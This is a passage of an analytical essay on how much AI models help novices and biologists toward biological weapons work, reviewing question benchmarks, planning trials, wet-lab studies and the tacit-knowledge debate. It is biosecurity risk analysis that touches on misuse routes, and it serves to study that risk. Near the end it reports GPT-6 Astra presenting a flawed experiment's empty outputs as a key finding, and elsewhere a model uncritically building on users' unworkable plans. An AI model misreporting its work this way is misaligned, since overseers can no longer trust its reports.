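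Novices were also poor judges of their own answers. When they said they were 100% confident, those with models were right about 45% of the time, and those with only the web about 35%. The group with models also misjudged what had helped them. Only 12% of them called error detection the most useful thing the models did, yet the correction of major errors was one of the clearest differences between the two groups' written work.

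The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions from many fields. Novices with models scored 27.8% on it, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. But the researchers stopped collecting data on this set early because a few participants had found some of the questions online, so the result is not strong evidence that novices improved on what the models could do alone.

Experimental evidence therefore gives some support to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection that untrained users can't tell sound instructions from faulty ones. The users' poor judgement wasted much of the model's knowledge, but they still did far better than people who had only the web.

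This kind of bottleneck may not last. Novices would have scored higher on most of the sets if they had copied the model's answers, and people may learn to rely on models more as they use them. Some of the protection in these results comes from inexperience with AI, so it could disappear even if the models don't improve.

Copying expert skill works less well outside a test. Every question on the virology test includes a description of the problem by an expert who knew which details mattered. A novice in a lab would have to write that description and might leave out the one fact needed for a good answer. In real work, users get less from the model both because they ask badly and because they judge its replies badly, and these trials mostly measured the effect of bad judgment.

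### Planning trials with trained biologists

Writing a plan is a harder test than answering a question, because every part of the plan has to be right. Developers have therefore asked biologists to write complete plans, which specialists mark. In the trial for Mythos Preview, people with doctorates in biology but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a procedure for a difficult virology task already in the published literature. The marking scheme had 96 points and listed 18 critical failures, any of which would make the whole procedure fail.

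| Group | Size | Average critical failures (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet. Secondary accounts put the scores at 0.64 and 0.37, but the summary *Section 2* lists 0.27 for a control group, and there were two control groups, from separate trials. The failure counts are more reliable because Anthropic states them in the text of the card.

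No participant produced a complete procedure. The best plan had two critical failures, and Anthropic had said in advance that it would consider an average below 1.8 notable. If nobody corrected the plans, one with two critical failures would fail, as would one with seven, so a better score in this range would not mean a better outcome. In practice, a trained person might notice and fix a mistake, and a plan with fewer mistakes leaves less to fix.

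The model on its own did about as well as the biologists who used it. With five runs and 12 people, this could easily be chance, but it suggests that even a doctorate in biology added little to the written plan. The groups are also too small to rank with confidence. Users of the newer Opus 4.6 did worse than users of Opus 4.5, possibly because they had three days to finish instead of four.

In a second trial, ten biologists with doctorates used Mythos Preview to write plans for a catastrophic scenario. Expert graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed, and they thought the overall results were no better than with earlier models. They also saw the model build on users' unworkable ideas without challenging them. Specialists did better, and Anthropic says they could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios. It sees this as a sign that the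 model multiplies abilities people already have.

The specialists who directly questioned the model rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could offer). The median rating was 2, for help that saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4.

#### The null results of 2024

Earlier trials had found much less. In 2024 RAND published a study in which 36 people, with different levels of training, planned a biological attack on paper. Those with a language model did not do significantly better than those with only the internet. Scores were slightly higher with one of the two models and slightly lower with the other. Participants also complained of refusals, so the results partly reflect the models' safeguards.

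OpenAI ran its own trial that year on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave some people in each group a version of GPT-4 that would answer risky questions. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with the model scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

These two studies are poor evidence about current models, although people sometimes cite them to show that AI gives no uplift. They were reasonable evidence about the models of 2023, but even then a small trial could easily have missed a modest effect, and OpenAI's averages leaned towards some benefit. The later trials used different tasks and marking, so nobody can calculate how much of the change in results came from better models. Still, Zhang and colleagues found a large enough effect that it is hard to maintain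 that access to a model makes no difference to written work.

### Answers and outcomes

The main objection to all this evidence is that it measures answers rather than the real-world outcomes that determine harm. Multiple-choice questions include the right answer among the options, unlike real problems, and a written plan hasn't been tested in a laboratory. Anthropic itself stresses that even if the written procedure in its trial were perfect, a large gap would remain between writing it and carrying it out.

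Evaluators accept much of this, and some have tried to make the tests more realistic. SecureBio says its newer benchmarks are meant to test abilities that matter for real misuse, beyond textbook knowledge. Turner reports that OpenAI has begun asking models to predict the results of 21 experiments that academics had not yet made public. This comes closer to testing Collins and Thorne's claim about knowledge that appears in no text, because the model can't have read the answers. Zhang and colleagues call for research on how their results carry over to physical laboratories.

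Their stronger reply is that written knowledge is necessary but not sufficient. Anthropic argues that a model can't significantly help people with basic training to make a known weapon unless it can combine published information and advise as a typical expert would. A model that failed the written tests would therefore be very unlikely to provide that help. Passing them shows only that one obstacle is gone, not how much the remaining obstacles matter. Brent and McKelvey think that safety assessments rely too heavily on those obstacles. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial of novices, however, found no significant benefit from models on a core set of tasks.

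By this argument, low scores are more informative than high ones. In 2023 a developer could cite poor results as a reason not to worry about a model's advice. The leading models of late 2026 score well above the experts on the virology test, so their developers can no longer cite it as a reason not to worry.

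## Manual skill in the laboratory

Someone still has to carry out a written plan, which in biology usually means working by hand with small amounts of living material. Collins's theory predicts that text will help only a little with somatic tacit knowledge of this kind. Zhang and colleagues found large gains for novices, but their trial can't test this prediction because it used computer-based problems. In a 2026 post for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, one of the main laboratory trial's co-authors explains that when models began to beat virologists on written questions in early 2025, it was still unclear whether a novice could use one to do laboratory work otherwise beyond them.

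### Eight weeks at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this question so far. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it in Massachusetts from June to August 2025 with 153 novices. Most were undergraduates, half of them studied a biological subject, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions, equal to about four weeks of full-time work.

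The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the best then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block risky requests switched off, so refusals can't explain much of the result. Everyone had four hours of training in using a model, then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers told them what to achieve in each task but not how to do it, and they could not ask another person for help. Scientists who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results.

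The five tasks used low-risk materials and together represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping living cells healthy), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and production of a harmless virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | Models and internet | Internet alone |
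|---|---|---|
| Measuring very small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

The researchers chose the last row as their main result before the trial began. Four people with models and five people without them completed the core set (P = 0.759). If models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the models about three times in four.

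Cell culture showed the clearest sign of a benefit, with 68.8% of participants with models succeeding against 55.3% of those without (P = 0.059). The P value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and when researchers test several tasks, one is quite likely to come close by chance. The gap was wider among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, at 79.7% against 62.5% (P = 0.025), but excluding the people who dropped out means the two groups are no longer purely random. Participants with models also finished cell culture about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts.

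The group with models also made more partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at every step except the last step of cloning, a larger share of the group with models succeeded. So the models seem to have helped people start and get further, without helping many more of them finish in the time they had.

#### Why people preferred YouTube

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and participants with models rated it above any single model. Collins would expect this, since a video can show how a skilled person holds and moves things. The comparison slightly disadvantages the models, because participants could use several from three companies and may have split their votes among them. Participants with models used them more often than any single website, averaging 23 prompts a day.

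Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to think less of the help they were getting, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

The pattern across tasks fits the theory less well. Cell culture requires careful hands and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, so the researchers expected beginners to find it hard. But more than half of the internet-only group learned it without a teacher, and models seemed to help most with this task. Cloning required more planning at a computer, which text advice should have helped with, but models gave no advantage. No task was purely manual, though, so in cell culture, models could have helped only with the planning. The trial can't test Collins's other prediction, that earlier practice should make a large difference, because no participant had much.

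### What the trial can rule out

So few people completed the core set that one or two lucky participants could have reversed the main result. If two more people with models had succeeded, their group's success rate would have been 7.8%, compared with 6.6% for the group without models. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the tasks were far harder than expected. They calculate that, at the success rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect if models had doubled the odds of success.

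The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model, in an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that access to AI models makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this sort. On the assumptions of their analysis, there is a 95% probability that the true multiplier lies between 0.74 and 2.62.

If 10% of novices can do a task with the internet alone, the trial's best estimate is that about 14% could do it with a model from mid-2025, with an interval from about 7% to 26%. A threefold improvement is therefore unlikely and a tenfold one can be dismissed, but a doubling, no effect and a slight hindrance are all still possible. The researchers put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. The trial doesn't prove that models are no help in the laboratory, nor does it show that a large benefit is likely.

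The same method gave a multiplier of 1.32 for the whole core set, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Even a multiplier of 2.35 would raise the internet-only rate from 6.6% to only about 15%.

The interval accounts for chance, but not for the differences between this trial and a real attempt at misuse. A real attempt would be harder in some ways, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and everything in it, simplified some tasks and let people do them separately instead of combining them into one project. It would be easier if the attacker had more than eight weeks, some training or a newer model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

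#### The few who succeeded

Nine of the 153 participants completed the core set, including five in the internet-only group, who had no model and no teacher. In that group, about 14 people succeeded at cloning and about nine at virus production. If success at the two tasks had been unrelated, only one or two people would have managed both, but at least five did. Some novices were evidently much more able or persistent than others. An average over all novices is therefore a poor guide to the abilities of the best ones, who matter most for misuse.

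Specialists had expected many more successes. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts from 77 people, with medians of 12% for the internet-only group and 27% for the group with models. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%. Thirty superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in many fields, came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%.

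The groups of forecasters were small, so the ranking is uncertain. But the virologists' mistake resembles that of the former Soviet weapons scientist who told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that an anthrax weapon would be easy to make. People who have had a skill for years may forget how long it took to learn. This makes expert opinion a weak substitute for trials, including when experts warn that novices are close to succeeding.

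### Smaller and less complete studies

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, and five had only the internet. Each participant had two attempts at a common procedure that uses harmless bacteria and takes about three days.

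On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model finished, compared with one of the five without it. After two attempts, four people with the model and three without it had finished. This looks better for the model than Active Site's main result, but if the model made no difference, a first-attempt lead at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in four. Staff also briefly helped anyone who got stuck, so the results do not show what either group could have done alone.

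The authors call their study a pilot and argue that trials like this should concentrate on how people use a model, because the participants will always be too few and too varied for formal statistics. They are right that observation was the most useful part of their study. An early version used a model that could speak and watch video, which repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Volunteers found the video and speech distracting and mostly went back to reading text. The text-only advice from o1 was more accurate, but often so long that it slowed people down. Still, only a larger randomised trial can show how much difference a model makes, and Active Site managed to run such a trial two months after most of the models it used had come out.

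UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, states that in internal studies "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have access to a model. It also says that people who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. AISI gives no success rates for these studies and does not say how people without a model did.

In Active Site's trial, Hong and colleagues looked for the same link between model use and success in cell culture, but found no clear one. Their result is compatible with AISI's, because their estimate was in the same direction and very uncertain. Even a clear link would be hard to interpret, since people who ask a model many questions may succeed because they are trying harder.

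### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Researchers from SecureBio and RAND have re-examined participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks from the Active Site trial. Their findings complicate the obvious explanation that the models knew enough but the novices lacked manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrates on one step of the cloning task, in which participants had to make some choices before they began the practical work. The step needed only a computer, so a model should have been good at it.

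In the group with models, 60 of the 77 participants got as far as requesting materials for this task, and 12 succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what the 60 had used in their last attempt and found that only 29 had made choices that could have worked. The original analysis had counted 56 as choosing correctly, but that included people who had requested several options when only some were right. The higher count made it look as though 44 people had chosen correctly and then failed at the bench.

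| | Original count | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Those with a workable choice | 56 | 29 |
| Those who succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a workable choice | 21% | 41% |

The other 31 could not have succeeded with any amount of manual skill. Their models had often given them wrong advice, and they didn't know enough to spot it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes this weakness in untrained users. They lacked knowledge that experts can put into words, and this caused much of the failure that people had blamed on a lack of manual skill.

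A developer can correct a model's bad advice for all its users at once by releasing a better model, but each novice has to practise to gain manual skill.

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models released in 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The newer models are also better at handling the badly worded questions that novices ask.

#### Why a new trial might still disappoint

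Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the success rate at the practical stage "could be as high as 41%". The people who chose correctly may have been more capable in other ways, and many of those who chose wrongly might have failed the practical stage too. So the true rate for all 60 could be well below 41%.

If better advice had instead given all 60 a workable choice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes, or 32% of the whole group, compared with 18% of the internet-only group. Models would then have raised the success rate at this task to about 1.75 times the internet-only rate. Even under this generous assumption, the ratio falls inside the interval that Hong and colleagues published.

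Most of those who made a workable choice also failed, and cloning was only one of three core tasks. The success rate for virus production was below 20% in both groups, and correcting one source of error there might expose another. People also have to notice good advice and follow it, which participants in Zhang and colleagues' study often failed to do.

SecureBio has taken a side in this argument: nine days before the reanalysis, it published an essay calling the tacit knowledge barrier a myth. The reanalysis still deserves weight because it is based on notebooks that recorded what people did at the time, and the change from 56 to 29 is too large to come from a few doubtful cases.

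The forecasters in the study by Parry and colleagues expected slow progress. After seeing the results, their median prediction was that 7% of novices with models would complete the core set if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made these predictions before the reanalysis, and forecasters have often underestimated how fast models improve on written tests. But these forecasters' first predictions had overestimated how useful the models would be in the laboratory.

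Only another trial can settle this. No published wet-lab trial appears to have tested novices with models released in 2026, and none appears to have compared trained people with and without a model. The second gap may be more serious, because a trained person is more likely to catch a model's mistakes and already has the manual skill that a model can't supply. Active Site has said it wants to repeat its trial and that the same method could test people at other levels of training, such as PhD students.

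### Weeks for the hands, years for judgement

The essay that called the barrier a myth also gives the most explicit published estimate of how long laboratory skills take to learn. Jia and colleagues, SecureBio scientists with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, object to grouping everything from pipetting to diagnosing a mysterious failure under one heading, and propose a scale instead.

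| Skill | What it involves | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Separate movements, with a clear test of success | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Running a procedure | Doing every step in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Spotting known problems that have documented remedies | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure | Adjusting to other equipment, scales or local conditions | Months to years |
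| Diagnosing new failures | Solving problems that no document covers | Years |

They accept that the skills at the bottom of the table are real barriers to a novice. But they argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the skills near the top, which people can learn in weeks or months, so a society can't count on inexperience to protect it. They point out that American colleges awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that some 7,500 students, including teams from high schools, enter the engineering-biology competition iGEM each year. Instructions are easy to find, and many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error.

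The Active Site trial supports the top of this scale. At the start, so few participants could measure small volumes accurately that the researchers relaxed the standard for moving on to other tasks. By the end, about four in five had met the original standard without a teacher, and most had also learned cell culture. People usually mean these skills when they say a novice lacks the manual skill for laboratory work, and most of the novices acquired them in the equivalent of a month's full-time work.

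The best reply to SecureBio starts with the same trial, in which learning the separate skills did not let people do the whole job, and 94% of participants failed to complete the core set. A student on a degree course has a teacher, classmates and a laboratory where the procedure already works, and iGEM students usually have experienced supervisors. The fact that many people learn with that support is weak evidence about whether someone who works alone and must avoid notice could do the same.

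A deeper problem with the scale is that a novice whose experiment has failed doesn't know which row of the table applies. The cause might be a common mistake with a documented remedy, or it might be something that would puzzle an expert. Even the experienced physicists in Collins's sapphire study had this difficulty. Telling the two apart takes judgement that develops over years, and a novice may need that judgement before they can make good use of skills learned in weeks.

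Models can help with this, since they do well on written tests of recognising common failures from a description. They are less reliable at deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 real decisions from laboratory records, giving them only the information that the scientists had at the time. The two best agents, running on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint sometimes showed that they had the necessary knowledge, so this weakness may be easier to train away than a lack of knowledge.

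SecureBio's scale is also consistent with the low completion rate. It estimates that learning to run a procedure and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and participants had only about 156 hours. If that is right, many of them ran out of time while still learning, and a six-month trial would have produced more successes in both groups. The scale can't establish that harm requires only the skills near its top. That depends on the particular harm, and researchers can't test it openly.

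### Moving the skill into products and machines

People have always been able to avoid learning a manual skill by buying something that replaces it. A laboratory kit contains prepared materials and simple instructions, so the manufacturer's staff have already done the most delicate work. The kit also replaces some relational knowledge, because the user no longer has to know why one version of a material works and another doesn't. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that new tools bring new problems also applies to kits.

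Contract services go further by doing the work for the customer. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) is most concerned about an untested case in which a novice uses AI to design an experiment and then has trained staff, or an automated "cloud laboratory" that takes instructions over the internet, carry it out. Most of the manual obstacles in the Active Site trial would then disappear, and the large gains that Zhang and colleagues measured on computer-based tasks would matter much more. The novice would still need a plan without serious errors, and would have to show it to a company whose staff might recognise its purpose, a risk that someone working alone doesn't run.

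#### Trained hands and robot hands

OpenAI has published one study of an arrangement close to this, though with its own scientific partners in place of a contractor. In *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 proposed changes to a routine, harmless laboratory procedure. Scientists carried them out and uploaded the results, and the model then proposed further changes. The final procedure was 79 times as efficient as the original.

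This is good evidence that a model can contribute to practical work when someone else does the manual part. It is weaker evidence of uplift, because no second group of scientists tried to improve the procedure without the model. Skilled execution also mattered for judging which ideas worked. When the scientists retested the eight most promising versions, many showed smaller effects than at first. A novice might have had trouble telling a real improvement from a lucky result or a handling error.

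The same study tested a robot that turned plain English instructions into movements and used cameras to find its equipment. The robot ran the standard procedure and one of GPT-5's early improvements, as the scientists had done. The new version did 2.39 times as well as the standard one when people ran it and 2.13 times as well when the robot did. The robot could show which version was better, but its absolute yields were about ten times lower than the scientists' with both. Its builders had tuned it for variants of this one procedure, so the result doesn't show that it could take on unfamiliar work.

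Standard laboratory robots, which move liquids between containers, are more precise, but somebody has to program them. *ABC-Bench* (2026) includes a simulated version of this programming task, and its AI agents matched or exceeded human experts overall. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* cautions that every task in the benchmark involved programming, where the models outpaced biologists most consistently. Part of their lead therefore comes from being better programmers. SecureBio also tried the robot task in a real laboratory, but only with one model and one type of robot. For most of the models, the scores measure instructions written on a computer, not finished laboratory work.

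A model that can program such a robot removes a real obstacle for someone who already has access to one, but makes less difference to someone who doesn't. Using the robot still requires some skill, since people have to supply it, maintain it and notice when something has gone wrong.

#### A model that can see

With visual guidance, the novice would still do the work, but the model could watch and correct them, as Checkhov did when he visited Glasgow. Models have become good at a simpler version of this, answering the sort of question a novice might ask about a photograph of an experiment. In UK AISI's tests, they outperformed experts for the first time in mid-2025. The experts had scored 42%, 48% and 64% on the three sets of questions.

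That ability made no visible difference in the Active Site trial, which took place at about the same time. Four in ten participants with access to models never uploaded a picture, and those who uploaded more pictures were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. A photograph also shows the result of a mistake but seldom the movement that caused it.

Tests built on images from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary lab work, because published images may be clearer than the ones people take at the bench. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, therefore introduces 100 tasks that use raw laboratory data. OpenAI reports improvements between its two most recent generations of models and some remaining weaknesses. The tasks test how well a model interprets evidence that someone has already collected, so they don't measure live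 guidance. The closest published test of live guidance is the early version of the Los Alamos study, and models have changed a great deal since then.

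## Judgement, teamwork and local conditions

Even with written advice and manual skill, somebody still has to tell good advice from bad, diagnose failures that no document covers, adapt procedures to a new building and its equipment, and combine the work of people with different training. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the need for these abilities is the main reason AI will not deskill weapons work. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey think language models can put most of what matters into words.

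Many specialists hold the view that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley opposes. At a meeting summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), several participants stressed that language models can give a wider range of users, including malicious ones, biological knowledge and help with problem-solving. Others worried more about specialised design tools, which might extend what experts can do.

### The case against deskilling

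Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, has four premises.

One is that written instructions contain only what their writers managed to express, and are written for one place. Besides the anthrax weapon at Stepnogorsk, she cites the Soviet smallpox weapon, which another facility also failed to produce from documents and samples until the weapon's designers came to help. She treats adaptation as a separate problem from missing knowledge, because even a complete and correct procedure can fail where the water, equipment and staff are different.

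Collins's studies support this premise well for documents. A model can adapt its advice to the place a user describes, but only if the user knows which features to describe.

She also argues that know-how is spread across individuals, teams and organisations. Individuals have personal knowledge, some of it unconscious, which they pass on by working side by side for a long time, often without either person noticing. Teams have communal knowledge that exceeds the sum of what their members know, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. An organisation's habits of reasoning and how it divides work can also help or hinder learning. No single person can have all of this, she says, yet all of it is needed to repeat or adapt earlier work.

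"Necessary" seems too strong. The staff at Stepnogorsk produced a weapon that differed from the original, so they must have developed some knowledge themselves as well as inheriting some. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley allows that a group could create the knowledge over time, at a speed that depends on its starting expertise and whether its workplace lets people learn. On that reading, the premise implies a delay, as Dennis predicts for nuclear weapons, but it remains unclear how much of the delay a model could remove.

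Her third claim is that novices cannot check a model's answers. She adds that even experts, who can judge the advice better, still have to test it by trial and error in the laboratory. The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis of the Active Site trial supports her claim about novices, since many of those in the trial followed wrong advice without noticing it was wrong.

How much this matters depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a project involves 20 separate decisions, and one uncorrected error ruins it. A novice who follows a model that is right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of succeeding (0.9²⁰), while an expert who catches half of the errors has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰). If the model is right 99% of the time, the novice's chance is 82% and the expert's is 90%. Real decisions are not independent, and people can recover from many errors, but the calculation shows why this premise gets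 weaker as models improve. The argument about local conditions does not weaken in the same way, because a better model still receives only the information its user reports.

Finally, she says that most assessments are about whether AI could help a lone actor or small group design a biological agent, which is the first stage of weapons development. The agent must then be made into a weapon, and each later stage calls for different skills. The American and Soviet programmes both had agents that failed partway through the process. She wants analysts to ask which stage a technology speeds up, whether the effect extends to later stages, and what new complications it brings.

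This is a fair criticism of most of the trials described so far, which test written problems or basic laboratory work. But help at an early stage can still do harm. If every stage has to succeed and the stages are independent, doubling the chance of success at one stage doubles the chance of overall success, though that chance remains tiny if the other stages are nearly impossible.

### The case that words are enough

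Brent and McKelvey define tacit knowledge as knowledge relevant to a technical project that people cannot easily articulate. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on their paper, points out that on this definition, knowledge stops being tacit once someone puts it into words. Brent and McKelvey propose breaking tacit knowledge into separate capabilities and asking whether a model could give guidance in words on each one.

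They begin with a person who did difficult technical work without training, and look at how he succeeded. From his case and past efforts to document laboratory work on viruses, they list "elements of success" that a model could describe. They then question models to see whether the descriptions are accurate.

Brent and McKelvey describe a Norwegian right-wing extremist who had no scientific training, learned from material he found online, and built a bomb that killed eight people in Oslo in 2011. They stress that he did more than follow instructions. He chose between alternatives according to his circumstances and kept working on unexpected problems until he solved them. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, that kind of judgement takes experience. Brent and McKelvey also assert that his chemistry was easily more complex than the manipulations scientists use when working with animal viruses.

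For the last step, Brent and McKelvey discussed a demanding virology task with three 2024 models and report that all three gave accurate guidance. They conclude that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

The conversations are weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. The two researchers asked the questions and judged the answers, so the exercise did not test whether a novice could do either. It also tested only what the models could describe, since nobody had to make the advice work in a lab. In the Active Site trial, novices using models about a year newer completed the core tasks no more often than people with only the internet. A few exceptional users might still have done better, but the conversations provide no evidence either way.

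Part of the dispute is about definitions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that some analysts reduce tacit knowledge to tips that people can readily state, and under Brent and McKelvey's definition a tip is no longer tacit knowledge once somebody has stated it. Both sides could accept that a model might tell a laser builder to shorten a wire. They disagree about what is left to learn once a model has supplied every such tip. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks most of the skill in a weapons programme is left, while Brent and McKelvey take the Norwegian case to suggest that a motivated person can work out the rest.

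They acknowledge that other obstacles exist. In an article written with Jason Matheny, RAND's president, they concede that some groups cannot get access to the right laboratories, but say that "those barriers are falling apart" (quoted in Hiebert, *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What’s the Real Risk?*).

### One bomb and a handful of large programmes

Brent and McKelvey chose the Norwegian case because it was a success. This one case shows that an untrained person can sometimes do such work, but it doesn't show how many others tried and failed.

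The case also dates from 2011, when no chatbot could have helped him. He made up for his lack of training with reading and persistence, so the case is better evidence about determined people than about AI. A model might have saved him time, but the case provides no evidence about people with the same aims and less patience, who would be the larger worry.

Moving from explosives to biology adds further difficulty. Aum Shinrikyo succeeded with a chemical weapon but not a biological one, though its chemists were also better trained than its biologists. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses that living agents are sensitive to handling and surroundings, which makes them less predictable than most chemicals. Tasks also differ in how easily a worker can tell that something has gone wrong, which a comparison of complexity leaves out. Builders of the TEA laser knew at once whether it worked, while the physicists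 measuring sapphire could not tell what a low reading meant.

The novices in the Active Site trial are a better guide to biology than a bomb-maker is. Most of them failed, and their tasks were far easier than making a weapon. But a few completed the core tasks with only the internet, getting much further without training than the average suggests. This fits the lesson Brent and McKelvey draw from the Norwegian case.

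Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence has the opposite weakness, since it comes mainly from large state programmes, but some of her premises do not depend on a programme's size. Collins found that instructions were incomplete and tied to local conditions even in laboratories with a few physicists each. An untrained person working alone is also even less able to check a model's answers than a ministry that employs scientists.

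Her argument about teams is harder to apply to a few people in one room, who can talk freely but have fewer kinds of training between them. Their small number is a disadvantage if their aims require many specialities, but it may not be if their aims are modest.

The premise about later stages also assumes that the goal is a mass-casualty weapon. Her case is therefore strong against the claim that AI lets anyone build such a weapon, but it offers much less reassurance about smaller attacks.

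Both sides think that current safety assessments are poor. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants researchers to watch working scientists use AI in real experiments and record what goes wrong and how the scientists deal with it. Brent and McKelvey want benchmarks built around the whole structure of a technical project. In the first version of *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025), they concede that it may already be too late for better benchmarks to make a difference.

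### Whether models supply judgement

An untrained user's poor judgement would matter less if the model had good judgement. The most careful measurement of models' judgement comes from AI research, where experiments run on computers and a model can try dozens in a few days.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well models design experiments and draw conclusions from them. They wrote eight new research problems, such as choosing the data for training a language model. The model described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent ran it and reported the results. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, who worked with the same coding agent and limits. The best expert attempt at each problem became the standard.

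They express the result as a multiplier:

*m* = *C*(expert) / *C*(model)

Each *C* is the number of computing hours needed to reach the worse of the expert's and the model's final scores. If the expert finished with that score after 40 hours and the model reached it after 20, *m* is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), although it refused one of the eight problems. An attempt with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and an expert's attempt cost $9,123 including salary.

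The multiplier for leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final result, regardless of computing used, has doubled only every 14.6 months. The speed at which models reach an expert's level has therefore improved much faster than their ability to exceed it.

The models remained worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real or due to chance. The strongest experts began by measuring how far scores varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Mistaking a lucky result for a real one wastes a few hours of computing in software, but could waste weeks in a biology laboratory.

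Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. They found none in the experts' submissions either, so on problems of this size the experts were also winning by choosing and adapting known methods. That skill is enough for much troubleshooting, where most failures have causes that someone has met before.

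#### When nobody provides a score

In all eight problems, a model could find out quickly and reliably how well it was doing, which is seldom possible in laboratory work. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore also ran four of the problems without telling the model how they would score its work or showing it any scores along the way.

| Model | Multiplier with scores | Multiplier without scores |
|---|---|---|
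| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Hiding the score from the models cut both multipliers by half or more. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the experts could still see their scores. The result fits the idea that a model's judgement depends on clear feedback. But the newer model was about nine times as efficient as the older one without scores and eight times with them. If that pattern holds up, models' judgement without clear feedback starts from a lower level but improves just as fast.

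#### Work with no right answer to check

Models did worse on the ordinary work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026), staff graded six models by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and none met it on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. They did better where the job was well defined, and two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

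Much of diagnosing a new failure is telling a fault in the set-up from a real finding. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Kelly Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example from an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra failed to do this. It ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. GPT-6 Astra reported this as a key finding about the models' abilities.

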